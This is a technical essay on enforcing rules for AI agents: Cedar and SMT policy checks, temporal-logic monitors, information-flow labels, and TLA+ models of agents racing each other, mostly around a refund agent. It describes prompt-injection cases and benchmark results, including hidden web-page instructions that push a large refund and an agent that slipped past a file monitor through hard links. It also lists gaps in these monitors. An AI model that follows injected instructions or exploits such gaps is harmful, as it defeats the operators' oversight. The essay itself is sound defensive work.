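|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The logged-in customer | The login system |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | The language model |
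| Arguments | Order 1182, 800 dollars | The language model |
| Context | Identity verified, no approval on record | The harness |

An example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows why the last column matters so much. Platinum customers get a bulk discount if they order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, so the model cannot invent it, but the model supplies the quantity in its call. A policy can limit the quantity to certain values but cannot establish that the customer ordered that many. An approval must never be an argument of the call, because the model could invent that too.

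Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. If the company gives its agent a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool and somebody reports the problem. With the opposite default, the agent could use the tool freely and the company might not notice for months.

### The refund rule in Cedar

In a slightly simplified version of Cedar, with amounts in whole dollars, the refund rule looks like this:

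```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.verified &&
  (context.input.amount <= 500 || context.approved)
};
```

The first word is the effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The part in parentheses can restrict the principal (who is asking), the action, and the resource (what the action affects). This rule restricts only the action, so it applies to any principal and any resource. The conditions follow, with `&&` for "and" and `||` for "or". The harness sets `context.approved` to true only if it finds this order number and this amount in its set of approved refunds. The rule is the guard on `Pay` from the TLA+ specification, written in another notation.

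A company can also write the limit as a prohibition:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when   { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.approved };
```

In Cedar, a single matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules, regardless of their order. If a `forbid` rule blocks an unapproved 800-dollar refund, no `permit` rule added later can let it through.

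The `forbid` version is less safe when data is missing. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation produces an error. Suppose a bug in the harness leaves `approved` out of the context for an 800-dollar refund. Cedar then ignores the rule in either version. With the `permit` version, it denies the refund by default, but with the `forbid` version, it allows the refund if a broader rule permits it. Writing `context has approved && context.approved` prevents this, because the expression is false when the entry is missing.

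Cedar's validator catches many such mistakes before deployment. It compares the rules with a schema, which lists the actions, the kinds of user and the facts available for each request. It also requires a rule to check that an optional fact is present before using it. The validator depends on the schema correctly stating which facts the harness always supplies.

The language is deliberately small. It has no general loops, and AWS's *Limitations* notes that it has no floating-point numbers or regular expressions (a common notation for text patterns). Refunds with cents therefore need a decimal type with at most four decimal places, and text patterns can use only a wildcard. These limits will sometimes annoy a team, but they make the rules much easier to analyse.

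### Asking a solver what a change allows

Suppose the company wrote only the `permit` version. Customers complain that approvals take too long, and a manager decides that supervisors, who use the same agent from a staff console, should be able to settle refunds without asking a second person. A programmer adds a rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"supervisors",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
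  resource
)
when { context.verified };
```

For refund calls, the old and new policies are now two formulas:

```
Old  =  verified ∧ (amount ≤ 500 ∨ approved)
New  =  Old ∨ (supervisor ∧ verified)
```

The new policy grants nothing beyond the old one exactly when no request can satisfy New ∧ ¬Old, that is, when "new allows and old forbids" is impossible. Any request that satisfies this formula is one the change lets through. If there is none, the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. In this case the formula simplifies to:

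```
New ∧ ¬Old  =  supervisor ∧ verified ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved
```

An SMT solver returns a case such as this one:

```
supervisor = true, verified = true, amount = 10000, approved = false
```

The programmer set no upper limit. The solver could have returned any amount the rule allows, including 501 dollars, but 10,000 dollars makes the mistake easier to see. Testing the new rule with an 800-dollar refund would not have revealed it, because the manager wanted to allow that refund. The mistake is worse with an agent than with a person at a keyboard because, although the supervisor has logged in, the language model chooses the amount, and hidden instructions on a web page might cause the model to choose 10,000 dollars.

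The manager says the limit for supervisors should be 2,000 dollars, and the programmer adds `context.input.amount <= 2000`. The formula New ∧ ¬Old still has solutions, because the company does want to allow something new. The team should now exclude the intended change and ask whether anything else remains:

New ∧ ¬Old ∧ ¬(supervisor ∧ amount ≤ 2000)

This query has no solution, so every newly allowed request is a supervisor's refund of at most 2,000 dollars. If the company had also adopted the `forbid` rule, the first query would have had no solution either, and the manager would have learned that the supervisor rule had no effect.

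Swapping the two policies in the formula finds requests that a change newly blocks. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a programmer reorganises a to-do list application's rules, which stop interns from creating lists. The solver finds that the new rules block a request the old ones allowed, in which an intern called Aaron asks to see the lists he already owns.

People are bad at judging such changes by eye. AWS describes a discount that applies unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception to "limited-edition products and more than 200 items". The extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

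Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its translation into SMT formulas is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the analysis finds every difference between two policies, reports no false ones and always reaches an answer. On their example policies, translating and solving a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average, so a team can repeat the analysis after every edit. The analysis covers both values of `approved` but not how the harness sets it. If the harness records an approval that nobody gave, the company loses the money even though the analysis of the policy is correct.

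### From storage buckets to agents

Amazon first used this kind of analysis on its customers' cloud accounts. Customers write policies about which people and programs may reach which resources, and these combine with network settings in ways that nobody can check by reading. Amazon's Zelkova engine translates access policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The question "Is this storage bucket open to the public?" then has the same form as the supervisor query. The solver looks for a request from a stranger that the policy allows.

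In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, describes more than ten years of such automated reasoning. S3 Block Public Access covers millions of combinations of network settings and access policies. IAM Access Analyzer shows customers who can reach which of their resources, and it also offers checks against a customer's own security standards. As with Microsoft's driver checker, the subject is narrow and the checking is automatic, and Amazon can define "public" once for a very large number of customers.

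AgentCore Policy applies the method at a gateway between an agent and its MCP tools. The gateway blocks every call unless a Cedar policy permits it. The gateway's `tools/list` reply also omits any tool that the policy would always deny, so the model gets no indication that the tool exists.

An administrator can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. Software generates a schema from the descriptions of the MCP tools and validates the rules against it. It then checks for rules that permit everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because the author typed "and" instead of "or". In another, one rule permits gold customers' refunds below 100 dollars, but a second forbids all their refunds below 500 dollars, so the first rule has no effect. The administrator must fix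 any such problem before attaching the policy. The checks can still miss a rule that makes sense but differs from what the administrator meant.

The gateway governs only the calls that go through it, so a Cedar policy has no effect on tools that Anthropic's own servers run, such as web search.

NVIDIA takes a similar approach in OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. A supervisor program outside the agent's workspace checks outgoing requests, and it can allow reading but block writing through the same interface. It also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request passes the checks. An agent that hits a restriction can propose a change to the policy, but a person makes the final decision. OpenShell's Policy Prover uses the SMT solver Z3 to verify which permissions a policy grants.

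### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight in December 2026. Company rules often exist only in handbooks and procedures, and Greenlight is meant to bring them to the gateway. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps.

A language model first drafts the rules from material that a team chooses, such as business data, procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Logs are an imperfect source because they also record anything the agent did that it should not have done. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), these include combinations of access that could together allow an unintended action.

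Before accepting a rule, the team can see which scenarios and which recorded calls it would block. The refund company, for example, could quickly discover that a new rule would have blocked half of last month's legitimate refunds. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both enforce the rules outside the harness, where the agent cannot change them. The team can later supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for the team to approve.

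The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says AWS has documented the limits of these checks in some detail. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If `verify_identity` wrongly returns "verified", the proof about the refund rule still holds, but the refund goes to an impostor. Greenlight can't determine who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies this. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" might not stop a payment to "ACME Limited". Some checks end without a result. The permission check covers only the gateway the team names, so the agent may have access to another.

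Dickson recommends running new rules in log-only mode first, to see what they would have blocked, and giving each rule a named owner. He also recommends treating every result of the form "verified, assuming that..." as a list of assumptions the company still has to check, and keeping a person involved in irreversible actions until the rules have proved reliable. This advice seems sensible for a product in preview. Several large companies, including Delta Air Lines, have said they plan to use Greenlight, but their plans are not evidence that it works well.

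Dickson also says that Greenlight, unlike AgentCore Policy, supports rules that depend on what happened earlier in a task, which need a different kind of specification.

### The 35% argument

Garman introduced Greenlight with some arithmetic. In the speech that Mzekandaba reports, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The calculation is close. If every step goes right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps all go right is:

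0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, independent of the other steps, an agent completes 36.8% of 1,000-step tasks without error. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an agent that misunderstands a task may get many steps wrong in that task and none in the next. In the extreme case, where one task in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the others go perfectly, the error rate per step is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of tasks succeed. The calculation also assumes that one error ruins the whole task, whereas an agent can often read an error message and try again.

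The argument is a weaker reason to buy a policy product, because a policy prevents only errors that involve forbidden calls. It stops the refund agent from paying 800 dollars without approval or paying before the identity check, but not from refunding the wrong order, paying 40 dollars instead of 400, or turning away a customer with a valid claim.

Blocking a call also doesn't complete the task. Suppose the policy blocks half of the errors. If the agent finds a correct alternative every time, the error rate per step falls to 0.05% and the success rate rises to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it never finds one, the success rate stays at 36.8%. Even then the company benefits, because failing to send a refund usually costs it less than sending one by mistake, but customers would not notice any improvement in reliability.

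Garman also said that an agent cannot break a specified rule. This fairly describes enforcement at a gateway, but only for the rule as written and for calls that pass through the gateway.

### A policy for each task

A refund agent does the same job every day, so it can use one policy for months, but a personal assistant may have to summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. A policy broad enough for both jobs gives an attacker too much freedom during either one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the task proceeds.

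Progent's rules resemble Cedar's. Each one allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, prohibitions come first, and calls that match no rule fail. The agent normally receives a message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

Revising a policy during a task is risky because the revision is based on tool results, which an attacker may have written. Progent handles this with the containment query. Z3 checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where P is the current policy, P′ is the proposed one, and A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. If so, the change takes effect automatically. If P′ allows even one new call, the change needs approval, no matter how many permissions it removes.

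In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to the policy | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | First policy: search for that one email | Starting point |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a chat service | Allow reading emails and posting on Slack | New permissions, needs approval |
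| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Fewer permissions, automatic |
| One of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending emails | New permissions, approver can refuse |

The guarantee is that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. It doesn't prevent the first policy, which a language model also writes, from being too permissive. Shi and colleagues consider this acceptable because the model sees only the user's request when it writes that policy, and they assume the request is honest.

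The tests of Progent mostly used GPT-4o, both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, ASB (Agent Security Bench), the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

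In these tests, software approved every request for new permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The improvement came from the policies the language model wrote and from enforcing them strictly. In other AgentDojo tests, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. Refusing all new permissions led to a lower attack success rate than approving them all, and no attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed the first policy and every request for new permissions. That person would have had few requests to review, because only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

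The paper is less precise about task completion, which it describes as maintained on both benchmarks. Across different agent models, the completion rate stayed the same or fell slightly without an attack, and improved under attack. A cruder defence, which removes whole tools from the agent before it starts, did worse on both counts. It ignores a call's arguments, so it must either block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

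Models that were already better at resisting injections also benefited. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current agents will differ.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no permission rule can distinguish the attacker's hotel from a good choice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises a similar gap in Progent, which checks tool calls but ignores attacks on the agent's text. The paper also objects that malicious tool results may lead to looser rules, and that the guarantees depend on error-prone, hand-written policies. The solver's check answers the objection about looser rules only if somebody reads the requests before approving them. Shi and colleagues' own results for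 hand-written policies are more encouraging. When they wrote the rules for ASB themselves, using their knowledge of which tools to trust, the attack rate fell to zero. A refund company with four tools is well placed to write its rules the same way.

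## Specifying rules over sequences of actions and flows of data

Suppose the refund company gives its agent a fifth tool, `read_file`, to read price lists and complaint records. Reading the complaint records is fine, and so is emailing a courier about a parcel. But emailing the courier after reading the records may be unsafe, because the email could include information from them. A policy that checks each call separately has to allow both calls or forbid one of them altogether.

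Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. The refund rule got around this because the harness recorded the history and passed it to Cedar as the facts `verified` and `approved`. But then a programmer has to write ordinary code to track the history for each new rule, and Cedar's analysis does not cover that code.

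### Temporal logic over finite traces

A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and states in one run. Temporal logic can express where in a trace something has to be true. Dantas and colleagues interpret their formulas over finite traces, since an agent's plan has a last action. For a trace with positions 1 to n, three operators are enough here:

| Operator | Read as | True at position i if |
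|---|---|---|
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at every position from i to n |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some position from i to n |
| ◆φ | once φ | φ is true at some position from 1 to i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. "No refund before identity is verified" becomes:

□(refund ⇒ ◆verified)

The formula means that whenever the harness pays a refund, an identity check has already succeeded. The proposition `verified` stands for a successful result from `verify_identity`, so a failed call does not count.

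The formula does not mention the customer. If the agent verifies Anna and then refunds Ben, the trace satisfies it. If one conversation can involve several customers, the rule needs a variable:

□ ∀c (refund(c) ⇒ ◆verified(c))

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a logic of this kind, extended with time limits, to look for harmful sequences of individually ordinary tool calls. Rules about rates need a still more expressive logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic past-time logic can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps, but lacks the arithmetic to limit the rate of false alarms over a rolling window.

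### A monitor with two states

A run-time monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and checks it against a rule. For the first version of the identity rule, it only has to remember whether a check has succeeded, so an automaton with two states is enough:

| State | Identity check succeeds | Agent requests a refund | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Go to Verified | Refuse | Stay |
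| Verified | Stay | Allow and stay | Stay |

The two traces below contain the same three calls in a different order:

| Step | Good trace | Monitor | Bad trace | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fetch_page` | Unverified | `fetch_page` | Unverified |
| 2 | `verify_identity` succeeds | Verified | `issue_refund` | Refuses, stays Unverified |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | Allows, stays Verified | `verify_identity` succeeds | Verified |

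If the harness had paid the refund in the bad trace, the rule would have stayed broken even after the check succeeded in step 3. Because the monitor acts before the payment, the agent can request the refund again after the check. The version with a variable needs one such automaton per customer.

### What a monitor can decide during a run

The identity rule looks only at the past, so the monitor can decide it at every step. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" looks at the future:

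□(approved ⇒ ◇paid)

This is a liveness property, so the monitor cannot report a breach while the conversation is open. When a finite trace ends, the formula becomes true or false, but by then the monitor can no longer prevent the failure. If the agent runs indefinitely, the monitor can never report a breach.

A deadline solves most of this problem. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) uses deadlines for traffic laws, such as a rule that a car must start within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in its way. The monitor is idle until the triggering event, then counts down by one at each step. The required response makes it idle again. If the count runs out first, the monitor enters a violation state and stays there. The refund company would need a separate countdown for each refund, because otherwise paying one would cancel the deadline for another.

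The published automaton is slightly too permissive. When the limit is zero steps, the formula requires an immediate response, but the automaton also accepts a response one step later. The error hardly matters in the driving tests, where a step is a tenth of a second.

Even with a deadline, refusing calls cannot make a payment happen. The monitor has to alert a person or issue the payment itself.

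### A temporal rule at the gateway

Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's history. AgentCore Policy supports it, so such rules are not confined to Greenlight, as Dickson's comparison implied. Following the pattern of an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, and assuming that both tools take a customer number, the identity rule looks like this:

```
permit (
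  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.customer: context.input.customer,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

`formerly within 1h` is the operator ◆ with a one-hour time limit. The word `response` means that the rule matches a completed check, not just a request.

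A rule that enforces a spending limit should add up requests rather than responses. InfoQ retells an example in which an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, under a cap of 5,000 dollars. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because no responses have arrived yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. Tests that make one call at a time would not reveal this difference.

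The history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that could choose its own identifier could reset its spending limit by starting a new session, so the harness should assign the identifier. A condition can use at most the last 24 hours of history, which rules out a weekly limit.

The biggest drawback is that Cedar's automated analysis does not work on temporal conditions, so the refund company could no longer use a solver to find which requests a change to these rules would newly allow. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

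### Labels for trust and secrecy

A temporal rule can forbid all emails after the agent has read a secret file:

□(email ⇒ ¬◆read_secret)

This stops the leak to the courier, but it also blocks an email that says only that a parcel left on Tuesday. Information-flow control, which Denning described in 1976, labels pieces of data so that a rule can depend on what an email contains.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two kinds of label to an agent's data. An integrity label, trusted or untrusted, records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. A confidentiality label records who may read it, and in the simplest case is public or secret. A web page is public and untrusted, while a search of the company's own database returns secret and trusted data.

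When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each label. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this operation:

(public, untrusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) = (secret, untrusted)

A summary of a web page and a customer's file is therefore both unfit to publish and unfit to act on.

A finer confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and a join keeps only the readers on both lists. If Anna and the staff may read one record, and Ben and the staff another, then only the staff may read an email that draws on both. Before a value v leaves the system, the enforcement point checks every recipient r:

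send(v, r) is permitted only if r ∈ readers(v)

For an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, it also checks that no untrusted data influenced the decision to act.

The second check is hard to use with a language model. Once the model has read an untrusted page, nobody can tell which of its later outputs the page influenced, so the check has to treat all of them as untrusted. An agent that fetches one such page then couldn't make any payments for the rest of the conversation.

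### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the plan is a Python program. If a staff member asks the agent to send a customer the tracking number from a courier's page, the program might be:

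```
page   = fetch_page(courier_url)
number = quarantined_model("Find the tracking number", page)
send_email(customer_address, number)
```

An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. A hidden instruction on the page can make the quarantined model return a wrong number, but it cannot add a call to `issue_refund`, because the program was complete before the page was fetched. If the program also took the recipient's address from the page, the policy check would have to catch a malicious address.

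FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data that would make the model's context untrusted or secret, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

Hiding data from the agent in a variable works when the task's steps do not depend on that data. But if the agent is asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, it has to find out what they are. FIDES then lets a quarantined model inspect the variable and return an answer in a fixed format. The policy can be more lenient with some formats, such as yes or no, because they leave no room for an injected instruction, although an attacker may still be able to change a yes to a no.

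The CaMeL and FIDES projects both used AgentDojo, which contains 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals (*AgentDojo*, 2024). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data does not replace policy checks before tool calls.

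With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time. With the checks off, FIDES performed 6.3% worse than the basic agent because of its extra machinery. The larger gain with o1 suggests that such restrictions reduce performance less when the planner is better, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts the same for CaMeL.

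AgentDojo's scores for tasks completed during an attack should be read with some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some injected texts overwrite information the task needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent could not complete the task even with a perfect defence.

### Stopping the agent or warning it

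A monitor that finds a breach does not have to refuse the call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the author of a rule choose the response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

One AgentSpec rule requires the agent to ask the user before making a transfer to anyone outside the family. The other responses a rule can specify are to stop the task, carry out a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. Rule conditions are Python functions that can read the whole trace, so a rule can depend on earlier steps even though AgentSpec has no temporal operators.

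Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household robot with ten kinds of hazard. The agent carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules and none with them, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The test favoured the rules, because people had written them from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. When o1 wrote the rules, one of them banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

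ProbGuard, which first appeared as Pro2Guard, tries to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. The user defines unsafe states, such as the stove being on when the agent has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. The software reduces each moment of a recorded run to a few true-or-false facts and counts how often one combination follows another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the current run will stay safe, and it intervenes if the chance falls below a threshold.

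This is the source of a figure in Dantas and colleagues' review, which calls run-time monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents and cites a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions in one household-agent study. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun obtained it with a robot controlled by GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
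| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%. At least 38% of runs were safe but did not complete the task. ProbGuard intervened by adding a warning to the model's prompt, which the model could ignore, so strictly speaking ProbGuard did not enforce anything in this test. Stopping the run at the same threshold prevented far more unsafe behaviour, but only a tenth of the tasks were completed.

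The figure is therefore good evidence that timely warnings helped one small model with household tasks. It is weak evidence of how a monitor that refuses calls would affect a refund agent. An agent can also take fewer unsafe actions without completing more tasks safely.

### Following data through shell commands

A coding agent is harder to monitor than a refund agent because it can run any command. A harness cannot determine from the command `python report.py` which files the script opens or where it sends them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates the observed behavior into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, it makes the file changes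 permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

In their example, a list of the company's servers is sensitive, and the policy permits uploads of public files only:

| Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

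The first and third commands are identical. The label would also stay with the data if it were copied through any number of temporary files. A monitor that keeps only a history of events, like Dogwood's, has to reconstruct the chain of copies and can follow it for only a fixed number of them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a proof checker, and proved several facts about how it evaluates policies, including that adding a permissive rule can never override a refusal and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They also proved seven properties of the policy in their experiments for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the model's context if none is there at the start. A language model helped write these proofs, which is harmless because Lean checks them.

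The proofs start from the 11 kinds of action and don't cover the software that detects them. If that software misses a copy, the policy reaches the wrong decision even though every theorem is still true. Sistla and colleagues tested the software with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent found several gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. As the researchers fixed these gaps over three versions, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

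On recordings from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of these attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy to read, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

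The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out attacks that Tether cannot model, and because the researchers had refined their policy by repeatedly testing it on benchmark recordings. A company with a new policy should expect more mistakes at first.

The three systems also differ in what their authors proved and in how much they slow an agent down:

| System | What the user writes | Proofs about the checker | Added time |
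|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event, conditions and a response | None, although the rules have a formal meaning | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions |
| ProbGuard | Unsafe states and a minimum probability of staying safe | A limit on the error of its estimates, which needs at least 530 recorded runs for the household robot; the tests used 30 per task | Under 50 milliseconds per decision, with probabilities calculated in advance |
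| Tether | Labels for files and network addresses, and rules about actions | How it combines rules, and seven properties of one policy | No figure, but recording the system requests slowed the experiments |

### Labels that spread and actions nobody sees

When Tether's monitor cannot follow data exactly, it has to treat any possible flow as a real one. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved reads of secret or sensitive files. Typically, the agent had searched a whole folder for a word, which opens every file in it, and the monitor treated the agent as if it had read them all.

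Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one task in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor with Tether's error rate stops that attack and about 47 harmless tasks. Staff who have to review 48 alerts to find one attack may well start approving alerts without reading them.

A company can let someone relax a label, for instance by declaring a particular bill trustworthy so that the agent may pay the account printed on it. Without such exceptions, strict integrity rules block much ordinary office work, because bills, emails and customers' letters all come from outside the company. However, an attacker can try to exploit each exception.

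The opposite problem arises when the monitor cannot observe an action. Tether does not follow data through databases or background processes, so a cautious policy has to forbid both. It can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests. It also cannot detect an attack that writes bad code into a file the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which no rule about data flows can provide.

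In the refund system, `fetch_page` is probably the easiest channel to overlook, because the company will think of it as a tool for reading. The agent chooses the address, though, and an address can contain a customer's name and order number, which the website's owner can then read in its access log. The check on outgoing data therefore has to cover the arguments of `fetch_page` as well as the text of emails.

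## Specifying coordination between agents

Even if every agent follows the rules about its own tool calls and data, two agents can still duplicate each other's work. Agents that work together hand tasks to one another, take turns using shared files, and read and update the same records. A specification of this coordination can leave out almost everything the agents write. Coordination is also the part of an agent system most like the distributed systems that Amazon's engineers described in TLA+, because separate programs run at their own pace, exchange messages and share data. In both, errors often appear only when steps happen in an unusual order, which tests seldom reproduce.

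### Two agents and one refund

Suppose the refund company runs two copies of its agent, A and B. A customer complains about order 1182 by email and again in the chat, and each complaint goes to a different agent. The refund is 300 dollars, so it needs no approval. Each agent checks the ledger for an earlier refund and pays if it finds none. These four steps can happen in six orders:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Refunds paid |
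|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks | A pays | B checks | B stops | 1 |
| A checks | B checks | A pays | B pays | 2 |
| A checks | B checks | B pays | A pays | 2 |
| B checks | A checks | A pays | B pays | 2 |
| B checks | A checks | B pays | A pays | 2 |
| B checks | B pays | A checks | A stops | 1 |

The customer gets two refunds in the four orders in which both checks come before either payment. A policy that looks at one call at a time permits both payments. The earlier TLA+ specification would not reveal the error either, because `paid` is a set, and adding the same refund to a set twice changes nothing. The new specification therefore counts payments:

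```
Check(a)  ≜  step[a] = "check"
             ∧ step′[a] = IF payments = 0 THEN "pay" ELSE "done"

Pay(a)    ≜  step[a] = "pay"
             ∧ payments′ = payments + 1 ∧ step′[a] = "done"

PaidOnce  ≜  payments ≤ 1
```

Here `step[a]` is what agent *a* will do next. The design has ten reachable states, and `PaidOnce` fails in one of them.

How often such cases end in a double refund depends on timing, so the rate need not be two-thirds just because four of the six orders are bad. An ordinary program may pay a millisecond after checking, but a language model can spend seconds or minutes generating text between the check and the payment. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old date although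 no component has malfunctioned.

Khan modelled four errors of this general kind in TLA+, and TLC found a counterexample for each with two agents and at most four operations. Khan also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another. In tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce extreme results, so these figures do not measure how common the problem is in practice.

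### Claims, crashes and deadlocks

The usual repair is to combine the check with a claim on the order:

```
Claim(a)  ≜  step[a] = "check"
             ∧ IF owner = none
                 THEN owner′ = a ∧ step′[a] = "pay"
                 ELSE step′[a] = "done"
```

The claim is atomic, meaning that no other agent can act while one agent is reading and changing `owner`. Every action in TLA+ is atomic, so the specification assumes atomicity that the real software has to provide. A database can provide it with a single conditional update. Prompting each agent to claim the order before paying is not enough, because the agents would again read first and write later.

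With `Claim` in place of `Check`, nine states are reachable and `PaidOnce` holds in all of them. The team should also check that the agents cannot deadlock before they finish. Only two of the nine states have no next step, and both agents have finished in those states, so the repair causes no deadlock.

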